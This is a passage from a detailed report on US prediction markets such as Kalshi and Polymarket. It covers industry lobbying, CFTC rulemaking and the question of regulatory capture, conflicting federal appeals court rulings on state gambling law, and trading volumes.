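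The sportsbooks have spent far more on elections. They have given $70 million to Win for America, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). Common Dreams reports that DraftKings gave at least $34 million of this and FanDuel at least $27 million, and that the committee passes the money to two affiliates, one focused on Republicans and the other on Democrats. Event contracts are only one of their concerns. Popular Information's *DraftKings and FanDuel spending millions on 2026 midterms, new filings reveal* reports that both companies also oppose bills that could restrict gambling advertising.

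Kalshi's founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara, give to candidates in the small amounts the law allows. NOTUS's *Kalshi’s Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* reports that Mansour donated to more than three dozen members of Congress in the 2026 election cycle. NOTUS's *Kalshi Co-founders Are Hedging Their Bets on 2026 Midterms* reports that the founders gave a combined $14,000 to Angie Craig, a Democrat who ran for the Senate in Minnesota in 2026. Smiley found that Mansour gave $29,000 to New York Democrats. Eugene Vindman, a Democratic congressman from Virginia who received the maximum from both founders, told NOTUS that he had spoken to them but couldn't say he had "felt any of that influence".

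So the side that lost at the CFTC had the larger disclosed budget. The figures leave out lawyers' fees and advertising, such as the banners and posters Kalshi put up around Washington. Kalshi's most effective spending was probably on its 2023 lawsuit against the CFTC, which lobbying reports don't cover.

### Former officials and the president's son

Kalshi has more than two dozen federal lobbyists, almost all of whom have worked in Congress, according to NOTUS. They include two former legislative directors for Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, and a former communications director for Senator Jeff Merkley, one of the industry's fiercest critics. One of Polymarket's three lobbyists advised all three of Trump's presidential campaigns, and another, Keaghan Ames, was a senior policy adviser to a CFTC commissioner. Kalshi also launched a trade group, the Coalition for Prediction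 Markets. Its president is the former Democratic congressman Sean Patrick Maloney, and its senior adviser is Patrick McHenry, a Republican who briefly presided over the House in 2023. Another group that Kalshi backs took on Taylor Budowich, who had been a White House deputy chief of staff until the previous year, according to The Block's *Kalshi-backed prediction market advocacy group debuts with support from former Trump aide* (2026).

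Opponents of prediction markets also hired people with political ties. A former adviser to the Senate's Republican leader lobbies for FanDuel, and Mick Mulvaney, a chief of staff in Trump's first term, leads a group called Gambling Not Investing (Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Critics Step Up Fight With New Advocacy Group* (2026)). Most industries hire former officials to get meetings in Washington, and Kalshi got such meetings. In a *Lobbying Report* (2026) filed with the Senate, its lobbyists Sara Slane and John Bivona named the CFTC and the Executive Office of the President among the bodies they lobbied between January and March 2026, and listed "rule proposal before the CFTC" among the issues. In those three months the agency withdrew its proposed ban on sports and election contracts and asked the public what should replace it. The law doesn't require lobbyists to disclose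 what they asked for or what officials answered.

Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, became a paid adviser to Kalshi in January 2025. He owns a $300,000 stake in the company, according to a Financial Times report that NOTUS cites, and has also invested in Polymarket. His father wrote in May 2026 that it was "critically important" for the CFTC to keep exclusive authority over prediction markets. On 14 June, four days after the CFTC issued its main proposal, Polymarket advertised prominently at a cage-fighting event on the White House lawn.

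The president nominates the CFTC's commissioners, and his son gains if they are lenient. That is a conflict of interest whether or not it changed any decision. Critics can object to it without proving bribery, and a regulator who made the same decisions for good reasons would still find it hard to convince people of that.

The companies say they want regulation. Bivona, Kalshi's head of federal government relations, told NOTUS that the company was leading a bipartisan push to protect consumers, exclude minors and make bans on insider trading standard across the industry. Kalshi has endorsed a bill that would stop the president and members of Congress from trading. Olivia Chalos, a Polymarket lawyer, said a uniform federal framework "serves the interests of responsible market operators" and of their customers. These statements are probably sincere, but the proposals Kalshi endorses limit who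 may trade and do not restrict the sports contracts that account for most of its trading.

### Quintenz and Selig

Brian Quintenz, then a CFTC commissioner, said in 2021 that the agency should have permitted ErisX's football contracts, and he also argued that Rule 40.11 contradicted the statute. He later joined Kalshi's board, and in 2025 Trump nominated him to lead the CFTC. *Ex-Senator* (O'Boyle, 2025) reported that observers expected him to let sports contracts continue, but the nomination failed later that year.

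Quintenz held his views before Kalshi had any financial tie to him, so the company may have chosen him for them. His failed nomination is also slight evidence against the idea that Kalshi controlled appointments, because the administration had nominated a Kalshi director to lead the company's regulator and then let the nomination fail.

Michael Selig, who got the job instead, had been chief counsel to the cryptocurrency task force at the Securities and Exchange Commission and before that a lawyer in private practice. In November 2025, before the Senate confirmed him, he assured lawmakers that he would defer to the courts on sports contracts, according to Front Office Sports. The law firm Orrick had therefore expected him to wait and see (*Battle Lines Harden Over Prediction Markets*, 2026). On 4 February 2026 he withdrew the proposed ban, and on 17 February the CFTC filed a brief supporting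 Crypto.com in its case against Nevada. On 2 April the administration sued Illinois, Connecticut and Arizona to stop them applying their gambling laws to prediction markets (Michigan Public, 2026).

In a letter of 13 February, before the CFTC filed that brief, a group of senators criticised the withdrawal of the proposed ban and Selig's hints that the agency might intervene in the exchanges' lawsuits (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). In April, Schiff and several colleagues complained that Selig had said at his confirmation hearing that it was "irresponsible" to prejudge whether sports contracts were gaming, and had then publicly said he strongly disagreed that prediction markets break the law. Selig answers that Congress gave the CFTC sole authority over these markets and that he is defending it. He can reasonably say that arguing before a court is compatible with deferring to it, but his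 actions are harder to reconcile with an open mind on whether sports contracts are gaming.

### Senator Lincoln's change of mind

In 2010 Blanche Lincoln told the Senate that the CFTC should prevent contracts on events such as the Super Bowl because people would use them "solely for gambling". She now lobbies, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by Kalshi* lists her and one of her former Senate aides among the company's lobbyists. In 2024 the CFTC relied on her 2010 remarks to support its proposed ban. She objected that the proposal "goes well beyond what we intended", in a passage that a member of the public copied into a public comment to the CFTC.

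In July 2025 she wrote to the CFTC again, on her firm's letterhead (Lincoln Policy Group, 2025). She argued that the Super Bowl has "strong commercial value" because of its effect on advertising, clothing sales and hotels, and that banning contracts on sport or elections would be "a grave mistake". She introduced herself as a primary author of the 2010 provisions and did not mention Kalshi. Three weeks later she and six other former members of Congress filed a court brief supporting Kalshi. They disclosed in it that the company pays her firm a retainer, but said it had contributed no money intended for the brief. Collin Peterson, the committee chairman who had been sceptical of film futures in 2010, was among the signatories.

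In her letter of 30 April 2026, she repeats the point about the Super Bowl. She also says the CFTC should prohibit contracts on specific acts of terrorism, the assassination of named people and military operations, but not contracts that help people manage real economic risks.

She has consistently held that the CFTC should decide. In 2010 she wanted it to have the power to stop sports contracts, and she still says the choice belongs to the CFTC and not to the states. But she has reversed her view of the contracts' commercial value. In 2010 she said they would serve no commercial purpose. She now cites the advertising and hotel bookings that the Super Bowl generates, but it generated those in 2010 too, and they don't show that the contracts themselves serve a commercial purpose. A hotel in the host city fills its rooms whichever team wins. A company that prints shirts for one of the finalists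 does have money riding on the result, but few of Kalshi's customers have a business stake like that.

Her account of the law has also changed. O'Boyle notes that in 2010 she said an event contract could be contrary to the public interest even if the event had a legitimate economic impact. In 2025 she wrote that the CFTC may prohibit a contract only if it finds that the contract has "no commercial utility", a condition the Special Rule does not contain.

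In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC quoted her new letter to support judging contracts one at a time, naming her firm but not the firm's client. The agency had discounted what she said in 2010 because of its doubts about floor speeches. Those doubts should also apply to a letter she wrote sixteen years later for a firm with an interest in the answer. The letter probably changed nothing, though, because the CFTC's legal argument depends on the words "may determine" in the statute.

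### What would count as capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the academic volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), say that capture happens when an industry, by its own deliberate action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They think people make the accusation too easily, because a policy can help an industry for other reasons, such as an election or an honest change of opinion. Someone who alleges capture should therefore do the following:

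1. Say what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring this about, and acted effectively enough to be a plausible cause of a good part of the shift.

The forty-one attorneys general who wrote to the CFTC in April 2026 think the public interest requires leaving sports betting to the states, and their letter cited medical research on gambling disorders. The industry thinks supervised exchanges serve the public better than foreign websites do. The CFTC has moved a long way from the public interest since 2024 if the attorneys general are right, and closer to it if the industry is.

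The new rule lets a contract on a missile strike trade for up to 100 days before the CFTC prohibits it, which is hard to defend on either view. But the change is also a poor example of regulatory capture, because Kalshi's co-founder had asked the agency in April to draw "firm lines" around terrorism, assassination, war and casino-style gaming. The agency was looser on war than Kalshi, its largest regulated prediction market, seemed to want. Kalshi may not have meant a ban in advance, though, since the trade group it launched objected to the old advance ban. Selig's reading of the statute explains the agency's choice better than lobbying does.

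Policy moved towards the industry's position. CME Group, Coinbase and the Coalition for Prediction Markets all asked the CFTC to abandon the blanket prohibition in Rule 40.11, and it did. Robinhood also wanted "gaming" to mean only games of chance played for stakes, which would have put football outside the Special Rule, but the CFTC included football in its definition.

The industry's intent is also clear, because its lobbyists described their aims in signed reports. The companies had access to officials, some favourable decisions came soon after they gained political friends, and the president's family shares their interest. But no one has published evidence that a payment or a job changed any official's decision. A timeline of all the events helps in judging whether lobbying and personal ties were nonetheless a plausible cause.

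### What came first

- **June 2023:** Commissioners Mersinger and Pham vote against reviewing Kalshi's election contracts, and lose by three votes to two.
- **September 2024:** Judge Cobb cancels the ban on those contracts.
- **November 2024:** Donald Trump wins the presidential election.
- **December 2024:** Crypto.com certifies its Super Bowl contract.
- **January 2025:** Donald Trump Jr. joins Kalshi as an adviser, Rostin Behnam steps down as the CFTC's chairman, and Kalshi certifies its first sports contracts.
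- **May 2025:** The CFTC, with Pham in charge, drops its appeal over election contracts.
- **July 2025:** Kalshi registers its own staff as lobbyists.
- **December 2025:** Selig takes over from Pham.
- **February to April 2026:** The CFTC withdraws its proposed ban and asks the public what should replace it, the industry's lobbying reaches a record, and the administration sues three states.
- **June 2026:** Selig proposes the new rule.
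- **December 2026:** Selig adopts it.

Judge Cobb's ruling let Americans trade on the 2024 elections on a licensed exchange. If she had upheld the ban, Kalshi would have missed those elections but would probably still have got its contracts within a year or so, because Pham, who had opposed the appeal, took charge of the CFTC in January 2025. The ruling did less for sports contracts, since Cobb's definition of gaming included games. It may still have emboldened the exchanges, because the CFTC lost the first time it had to defend a Special Rule ban in court.

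For sports contracts, the change of administration mattered most. Behnam's majority had banned election contracts and proposed to ban sports contracts. That commission would very likely have finished its review of Crypto.com's contracts and opened another of Kalshi's, and Judge Cobb's definition would have supported it. Kalshi would have sued, and would have had to explain why it had told judges that "sports are games". My best guess is that by the middle of 2025 the market would have included elections but not football, at least until a court ruled otherwise.

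Party alone does not explain the outcome. Quintenz, Mersinger and Pham, all Republicans, each took the exchanges' side on at least one vote or contract before Trump Jr. had anything to do with Kalshi. But the CFTC opened its review of ErisX's football contracts in December 2020, during Trump's first term, and its staff drafted an order to prohibit them. Something else changed between 2020 and 2025. Possible causes include the president's family ties, the growth of legal sports betting, the court's ruling and a new set of commissioners. The family ties may better explain how strongly the administration backed the exchanges than why it took their side. Suing states is unusual for a Republican administration, particularly when Republicans such as Utah's governor are on the other side, although agencies of all kinds defend their own territory.

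Self-certification let sports contracts start early and let the CFTC say little about them. Under prior approval, Pham could have approved Kalshi's contracts only by signing an order, which opponents could have challenged in court. They would have had a good case, because the text of Rule 40.11 still banned gaming contracts. A cautious lawyer would have told her to change the rule first. Selig needed about nine months to do that, from his request for comment in March 2026 to the final rule in December, so sports contracts might have started a year or two later than they did.

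The CFTC could hardly have finished its 2024 rule in time to protect it from quick repeal. Comments closed only three months before the election, and the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel regulations from the last months of the old one by a simple majority, with the president's signature. Even if the rule had survived, Pham's commission might not have enforced it, since it didn't enforce the ban that already existed. The CFTC's earlier delay in defining gaming mattered more. A definition adopted in, say, 2015 would have been safe from quick repeal and would have given the courts a clear text to apply when the exchanges started listing football contracts.

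Lobbying seems to have mattered least to the opening of the market. Kalshi lobbied from 2021 and still lost the CFTC's votes in 2023. The commissioners who backed it then were in a minority until a presidential election gave them control. Lobbying may have done more in Congress. By September 2026, members had introduced more than two dozen bills on prediction markets that year, but neither chamber had passed any significant limit on what the exchanges may sell. Senator Richard Blumenthal blames "opposition from the prediction market company" for holding up his own bill. Greg Landsman, a Democratic congressman, blames Republicans' unwillingness to restrain the administration. Most bills fail, so it is hard to tell how much difference the lobbying made.

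### Growing first

"Regulatory Entrepreneurship", a 2017 article by the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, describes companies for which changing the law is a large part of the business plan. They start in a legal grey area, grow until a ban would anger many customers, and then use those customers' support to get the law they need. Uber and Airbnb are standard examples. So is DraftKings, which grew on fantasy sports while states argued over whether they were gambling. DraftKings now pays lobbyists to defend state gambling regulation against Kalshi.

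Kalshi's early history doesn't fit, because it obtained a licence before it opened, asked for approval of its election contracts, held them back during the CFTC's review and sued when the agency rejected them. Its conduct from January 2025 fits much better. Senator Merkley told NOTUS that "once they won that court case, they've been full throttle ahead". Kalshi listed contracts that the regulation appeared to ban, expanded them while regulators and states objected, and lobbied on a large scale only afterwards.

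Growth then helped to protect the business, and money for lobbying was more a result of that growth than a cause of it. Kalshi, which investors valued at $22 billion in March 2026, could afford to hire lobbyists in Washington and, from February, in New York. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Ramps Up NY Lobbying as Lawmakers Consider Restrictions* (2026) reported that the New York contract was for $10,000 a month. The CFTC's new rule counts strong demand in a contract's favour, so the customers that exchanges won while the law was unclear now help to make the contracts lawful.

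This explanation is also more worrying than bribery in one respect. Disclosure rules and gift bans can limit the purchase of favours, but they do nothing about a company that the law allows to sell first and whose size later becomes an argument for leaving it alone.

### Why the film studios won

In 2010 the film studios defeated the CFTC in Congress, which banned box-office futures within weeks of the agency's approval. The opponents of sports contracts look stronger than the studios did, but they have not yet persuaded Congress to ban them. These opponents include casinos, Native American tribes, forty-one attorneys general and twenty-three Senate Democrats who wrote to Selig in February 2026, according to Dorson (2026), in *Congressional, Tribal Leaders Don’t Mince Words In Upping Pressure On CFTC*.

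One reason is that the studios had time to organise, because a year and a half passed between the first application for a film exchange and the first approved contract. When Congress acted, no one had traded a contract, so the ban took nothing away from customers. Crypto.com, by contrast, gave the CFTC four days' notice of its Super Bowl contract, over a weekend shortly before Christmas. By the time senators were drafting bills, a ban would have taken a product away from many voters.

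The studios were also nearly unanimous, whereas the sports business is split. DraftKings and FanDuel oppose their rivals' contracts but sell their own. The leagues, the closest counterpart to the studios, mostly asked the CFTC for safeguards. The National Basketball Association wanted exchanges to block players and officials from trading on its games and to end anonymous trading, and the college sports association wanted exchanges to report suspicious activity. Kalshi has signed partnerships with major sports teams.

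The studios also benefited because Lincoln put their ban into a financial reform bill that Congress was determined to pass. The casinos' association, the tribes' gaming association and hotel unions have likewise asked lawmakers to add a ban on sports contracts to pending cryptocurrency legislation, according to a letter that Semafor obtained. *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress*, by the Congressional Research Service, describes several separate bills that would prohibit whole categories of contract. President Obama had no stake in film futures and signed the 2010 bill, but President Trump has publicly backed the prediction markets and could veto a ban. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so his support, and perhaps his family's interest, may matter more in Congress than it did at the CFTC.

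## Can a state forbid what the federal agency allows?

Congress has not acted against sports contracts, but many states have tried to stop them with existing gambling laws. Nevada and New Jersey sent Kalshi cease-and-desist letters in March 2025, two months after it listed its first sports contract. According to City Journal, no state, tribe or gambling company had brought a significant legal challenge against Kalshi before it moved into sports. Kalshi sued both states, arguing that only the CFTC may regulate what trades on a licensed exchange.

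The lawsuits raise two questions: whether a sports contract is a swap, and whether the Commodity Exchange Act then preempts, or displaces, state gambling law. In practice, Kalshi must win on both. Three federal appeals courts have ruled, and each gave a different combination of answers.

### Is a sports contract a swap?

Kalshi argues from the statute's text that sports contracts are swaps. A contract can be a swap if it pays out on an event with a potential economic consequence. A team's victory is such an event, because sponsors, advertisers, television networks and the team's home city may gain or lose money from it. The word "potential" makes the test easy to meet. Even Judge Roth, who ruled against Kalshi in the Third Circuit, conceded that sports contracts "fit comfortably within the statutory definition" on a plain reading.

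Kalshi can also point to the Special Rule, which implies that some gaming contracts would come before the CFTC, and to the federal internet gambling law, which excludes trades on licensed exchanges from its definition of a bet.

The states reply that a word's broadest dictionary meaning is not always its ordinary one. People call the World Series an event, but few would call the Dodgers' winning it a separate event. The other parts of the swap definition deal mostly with interest rates, currencies and similar financial measures, which suggests that Congress had such measures in mind.

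The states' best argument is that a definition covering Kalshi's contracts would also cover the same bets at a casino and make them illegal. Roth thought the definition would even cover a bet between neighbours on a game of table tennis, because one of them stands to gain money.

The history also supports the states' position. When Congress wrote the definition in 2010, a 1992 federal law still barred states from authorising sports betting, and it stayed in force until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2018. It would be strange if Congress had kept that ban while opening derivatives exchanges to sports bets from the whole country without saying so.

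Kalshi's side answers that Congress told the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to "further define" the term, so they can exclude absurd cases. The CFTC's October 2026 exclusion for licensed sportsbooks is an example. But if so, the statute itself covers the casino bet, and only a regulation makes it legal. The two agencies also used this power in 2012 to exclude certain consumer transactions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement* argues that this exclusion covers wagers people make for entertainment, which would exclude most of Kalshi's contracts too. On that view, the CFTC should not change course without the SEC.

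### Does federal law then displace state gambling law?

If a sports contract is a swap, it falls within the CFTC's "exclusive jurisdiction". A clause after that grant preserves the powers of state regulators "except as hereinabove provided", which suggests that the exclusive jurisdiction takes some power away from them. If states could apply their gambling laws to a licensed exchange, one of them might ban futures on wheat or interest rates, bringing back the patchwork of state rules that Congress meant to end in 1974.

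The states answer that courts usually presume Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers unless it made that purpose clear. In 1905 the Supreme Court described suppressing gambling as one of those powers, and in 1978 Congress declared that the states should have primary responsibility for deciding which forms of gambling are legal. In another section of the Act, Congress did expressly "supersede and preempt" state gaming laws for certain transactions that the Act exempts or excludes. That section does not list trades on licensed exchanges.

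The Special Rule also gives the states an argument, because it mentions activity that is unlawful under state law. A federal court in Maryland reasoned that Congress therefore expected at least some state laws to operate alongside the Act.

Kalshi says it cannot obey both federal and state rules, because the CFTC requires an exchange to offer "impartial access" and a state ban would force it to turn away that state's residents. This is one of Kalshi's weaker arguments. The requirement was meant to stop exchanges from admitting only wealthy or favoured members. State-licensed sportsbooks already use geofencing to block customers by location, and New Jersey's lawyer told the Third Circuit that a company, Sporttrade, offers event contracts in the state while complying with both sets of rules.

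### The Third Circuit sides with Kalshi

The Third Circuit was the first appeals court to rule, on 6 April 2026. In its letter, New Jersey had threatened Kalshi with penalties under laws that carry fines of up to $100,000, relying partly on the state constitution's restrictions on college sports betting. Kalshi sought a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from acting while the case continued. Porter (2026) wrote for a two-judge majority in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* that Kalshi should get the injunction.

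Porter found that the contracts are swaps because a game's result can have economic consequences, and added that "the analysis need not go further". The preemption question then depended largely on how he described the subject of the federal law. He described it as trading on federally licensed exchanges, which Congress has taken over, rather than gambling, which the states have regulated for more than a century. He also held that New Jersey's ban would obstruct Congress's aim of uniform rules.

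The opinion is weakest on what the CFTC had done. Porter wrote that Kalshi's contracts were "presumptively approved" and that the agency had already certified many contracts on sporting events. The exchanges themselves had certified those contracts, and the CFTC's staff had said in September 2025 that the agency had approved none. The difference matters because New Jersey was resisting a decision that Kalshi had made and no federal official had endorsed.

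Roth argued in dissent that Rule 40.11, the 2011 regulation, explicitly banned gaming contracts, so New Jersey was trying to stop something that federal regulation also prohibited. In her view, such a state law "arguably" helps federal policy, and an agency cannot override state law by failing to enforce its own rules. She also found Kalshi's football contracts "virtually indistinguishable" from the bets that DraftKings and FanDuel offer.

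In the Third Circuit, a party asking for a preliminary injunction needs only a "reasonable chance" of success, one "significantly better than negligible", so the majority did not need to find that Kalshi would probably win. The ruling is therefore somewhat less final than its language on swaps suggests.

### The Ninth Circuit sides with Nevada

Nevada's case went the other way. Federal judge Andrew Gordon protected Kalshi in April 2025, but he changed his mind after hearing Crypto.com's similar case that October and lifted the protection. All three judges of a Ninth Circuit panel upheld that decision on 28 August 2026 in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (Nelson and Lee, 2026). Ryan Nelson wrote the court's opinion and Kenneth Lee wrote a concurrence.

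Nelson agreed with the Third Circuit that states may not regulate real swaps on a licensed exchange, but he did not think sports contracts were swaps. He adopted Gordon's distinction between an event and its outcome, and held that the event underlying a swap must be inherently connected with an economic consequence. Otherwise almost anything would qualify. Lee made the same point with the example of a New York Mets loss, which might lead fans to drink more beer but is not an economic event in any sense that matters to a swap trader.

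Kalshi said it differed from a casino because it doesn't set the odds or profit when customers lose. Nelson replied that the swap definition does not depend on who takes the other side of a trade. He also doubted the claim, noting that an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, trades on the exchange, and that Kalshi had removed references to the affiliate from a help page shortly after Nevada filed its brief.

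The judges then applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear language from Congress before concluding that it gave an agency power over matters of great economic and political importance. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sports in 2024. Nelson found it implausible that Congress had transferred regulation of sports betting to the CFTC through the words "event" and "associated with" in a law about Wall Street.

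This is a better argument than the one about outcomes. The statute covers a "contingency" as well as an "event", and who wins a game is an ordinary contingency. Distinguishing events from outcomes would also threaten election contracts, since people trade on who wins an election, not on whether it takes place. The Ninth Circuit left that problem to the lower court, which must now decide whether Nevada can ban Kalshi's election contracts.

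Nelson's other ground for the decision was Rule 40.11, which he held barred Kalshi's contracts until the CFTC amended it. This is in some tension with his conclusion that sports contracts aren't based on an "excluded commodity", because the rule covers only contracts that are. Perhaps he is best read as saying that Kalshi loses even if its own description of its contracts is right.

Nobody dissented, but Lee thought some unusual sports events could perhaps support a swap. The Special Rule says the CFTC "may" prohibit gaming contracts, which suggests that Congress didn't ban them all. He thought the court could put off the question while Rule 40.11 remained in force. The CFTC has since voted to replace that rule. Kalshi's attorney has argued that the new rule makes the Ninth Circuit's ruling moot, but the change removes only one ground for the decision. The court's view that sports contracts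 are probably not swaps doesn't depend on Rule 40.11.

PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Hands States Victory in Prediction Market Jurisdiction Fight* quotes Kalshi's litigation chief, Jovy Dedaj, as objecting that the judges should have left the issue to the CFTC. But Kalshi itself had asked a court to stop Nevada on the grounds that Kalshi's contracts were swaps, and the judges could hardly rule on that claim without considering what a swap is.

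### The Sixth Circuit goes further

A lower-court judge in Nashville protected Kalshi from Tennessee's regulator in February 2026, but three weeks later a judge in Columbus refused to protect it from Ohio's. The Sixth Circuit ruled for both states on 25 September in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), with Judge Julia Smith Gibbons writing for a unanimous panel.

The court held that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts are swaps, and that even if they are, the Act does not displace Ohio's or Tennessee's gambling laws, expressly or by implication. Ohio (2026) had argued for both conclusions, contending that "exclusive jurisdiction" does not take over the field of sports betting and that Kalshi's reading would make other federal laws ineffective.

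The second holding protects the states if the first one fails. In the Ninth Circuit, Nevada's position depends on the meaning of "swap", which the CFTC is trying to settle in the exchanges' favour with its October 2026 proposal. But in the Sixth Circuit, the states would win even if the proposal became law and the court accepted it. Kalshi has asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the CFTC's recent proposals "substantially undermine" the ruling, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*.

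| Appeals court | Are sports contracts swaps? | If they were, would federal law displace state gambling law? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit (April 2026, 2–1) | Yes | Yes | Kalshi |
| Ninth Circuit (August 2026, 3–0) | Probably not | Yes | Nevada |
| Sixth Circuit (September 2026, 3–0) | Not shown | No | Ohio and Tennessee |

A fourth court, the Fourth Circuit, heard Kalshi's appeal against Maryland on 7 May and had not ruled when the Ninth Circuit decided its case. O'Boyle's *Fourth Circuit Judges Wary Of Kalshi's Sports Contracts* (2026) suggested that the judges might think Kalshi was violating the spirit of the law but not its letter. Kalshi's lawyer told them that Congress meant self-certification to be passive and that Maryland simply disliked how the CFTC was regulating the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi's Contracts, CFTC Action Draw Scrutiny in Maryland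 Appeal* (2026).

### From letters to criminal charges

The states stopped waiting for the appeals to finish. Nevada sued Kalshi in 2026, and on 28 April a state judge who had earlier called the contracts "indistinguishable" from sports bets ordered it to stop offering them there. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi's Sports Contract Cases Turn on Three Textual Hurdles* reported that Kalshi had until 4 May to block Nevada customers. A Massachusetts court also sided with its state's regulators, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *Trading the Score*. In Michigan, a state judge threatened Kalshi with a fine of $120,000 a day. Gambling and the Law's *Why Congress and the Courts Should but Won't Outlaw Futures Prediction Markets* suggests the judge was influenced by the fact that Kalshi accepts customers under 21, the minimum age at the state's licensed bookmakers. California became the fourteenth state to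 sue Kalshi.

Arizona was the first state to bring criminal charges against Kalshi, in March 2026. On 2 April the Trump administration sued Arizona, Illinois and Connecticut. On 5 May, in a case Kalshi had brought, a federal judge stopped Arizona from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Arizona has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which has since rejected Kalshi's argument in the Nevada case. Utah followed with felony charges in October.

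The CFTC changed sides, or at least its tone, within a few months. In September 2025 its staff told exchanges to prepare for state enforcement. By February 2026 it was telling the Ninth Circuit that a ruling for Nevada "would reintroduce precisely the regulatory fragmentation Congress deliberately displaced". Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way* describes that brief as the agency's first in this litigation. Two months later the federal government was itself suing states. With these suits, exchanges no longer have to defend federal authority alone. The suits do not make the CFTC's reading of the statute binding, however, and the Ninth Circuit gave the agency's view no deference after hearing from its lawyer.

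Native American tribes have had a harder time than the states. Many run casinos under federal law and agreements with states. In November 2025 the judge in their northern California case refused to stop Kalshi, finding that it was for the CFTC to decide whether the contracts violated the Act. She wrote that she did not "take lightly" the effects on the tribes' sovereignty and finances (*2026 Membership Book*). The Ninth Circuit's later ruling should help them because, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out, Lee expressly mentioned the tribes' historical role in regulating sports gambling.

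### Before the Supreme Court

On 2 September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to hear its case, according to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). Its petition is one of three over the states' power to regulate sports contracts. In October, Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief urging the Court to take the case. Tupikova (2026), in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, reported that the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, whose 1987 victory in the Supreme Court opened the way for modern tribal casinos, did the same.

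These states disagree about gambling. A similar group that supported Nevada in the Ninth Circuit included Utah, which bans gambling altogether, and New Jersey, which has a large casino industry. They all want to decide for themselves, and some also have money at stake. In *Bad Bets*, Saunders (2026) argues that prediction markets draw tax revenue away from states, many of which spend their gambling taxes on public programmes.

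Two associations of gaming regulators gave the Court a more practical reason to hear the case. They pointed out that the same Kalshi contract is safe from state law in New Jersey but subject to it elsewhere (Tupikova, 2026, *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi*).

### What each ruling would do to the 2026 rules

If the Supreme Court agrees with the Third Circuit, the CFTC's public interest test will become the country's only official check on what sports contracts can cover. States could not add their own age limits, taxes or bans on college betting, so any further customer protection would have to come from the CFTC. Sportsbooks would have good reason to move as much business as they can to their own exchanges, where they would need no state licence.

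A ruling like the Ninth Circuit's would leave the new rule in force, but the rule would cover much less trading. The CFTC's examples of acceptable gaming contracts are mostly about professional sport, and more than 90 percent of Kalshi's trades in 2025 were on sport. The parts on war, terrorism and assassination would still apply. Exchanges could still sell sports contracts in states that allowed it, probably with a sportsbook's licence. The effect on election contracts would depend on the Court's reasons. They would be at risk if it held that an outcome is not an event, but safer if it relied on the states' traditional control of gambling and the major questions doctrine.

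Under the Sixth Circuit's fallback position, the CFTC could prohibit a contract nationwide, and each state could prohibit it within its borders. That would restore the states' power without a ruling that sports contracts aren't swaps, but the Court would have to explain why a state could ban football contracts but not, say, stock index futures, which many people also buy purely to gamble. The Court could draw the line at "gaming", the word in the Special Rule. A line based on each state's definition of gambling would be far less secure, since New York's definition covers a stake on almost any uncertain event.

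The Court might also find the definition unclear and hold that Congress left the details to the agencies. The October proposal would then become important, and the dispute would be over whether the CFTC can adopt it without the SEC. A win for the exchanges on these grounds might not last, because a later commission could change the definition again to exclude sports contracts.

If the Court declines all three petitions, the law will differ by region. The Third Circuit's ruling protects exchanges in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. The other two rulings favour the states in most of the West and in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. The new federal rule will apply in all of these states, but many of them could still prosecute an exchange that complies with it.

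## What happened once the public could trade?

The exchanges expected the prices of event contracts to be useful forecasts and the contracts to help businesses hedge. The CFTC warned in its 2023 order that election contracts would be poor hedges and might tempt people to publish false polls. Opponents of sports contracts expected gambling losses, especially among the young. So far the evidence mostly supports the exchanges on forecasts, and their critics on hedging and losses. Nobody appears to have documented election manipulation of the kind the CFTC feared.

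### How much people trade, and on what

Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets came to about $25 billion in 2025, which was small compared with the whole futures market. The CFTC put that market's notional value at about $31 trillion.

The venture capital firm a16z crypto counted $123.6 billion in trading across prediction markets in October 2026, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). That was 58 percent more than in September, which implies about $78 billion for that month. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026) gives a consistent figure of $19.46 billion for one week in late September, counting Kalshi and both of Polymarket's markets. One of Polymarket's markets is offshore and the CFTC does not license it, so these are not totals for American exchanges. Polymarket's American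 exchange traded about $14.77 billion in October, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026).

The a16z figure is notional volume, which counts each contract at its one-dollar payout whatever the buyer paid. A fan who buys 100 contracts at 10 cents stakes $10 but adds $100 to the volume, and adds another $100 by selling them before the game. A bookmaker would record a $10 bet. The gap between volume and money staked is widest for combos, which pay only if several results all happen and so are usually cheap. The Macquarie analyst's estimate for November, $30.8 billion, is about a quarter of a16z's October figure, partly because it covers only consumers.

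Chernikova (2026) reported in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* that sports contracts and combos made up about 85 percent of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November 2026. Financial and economic contracts together made up less than 1 percent.

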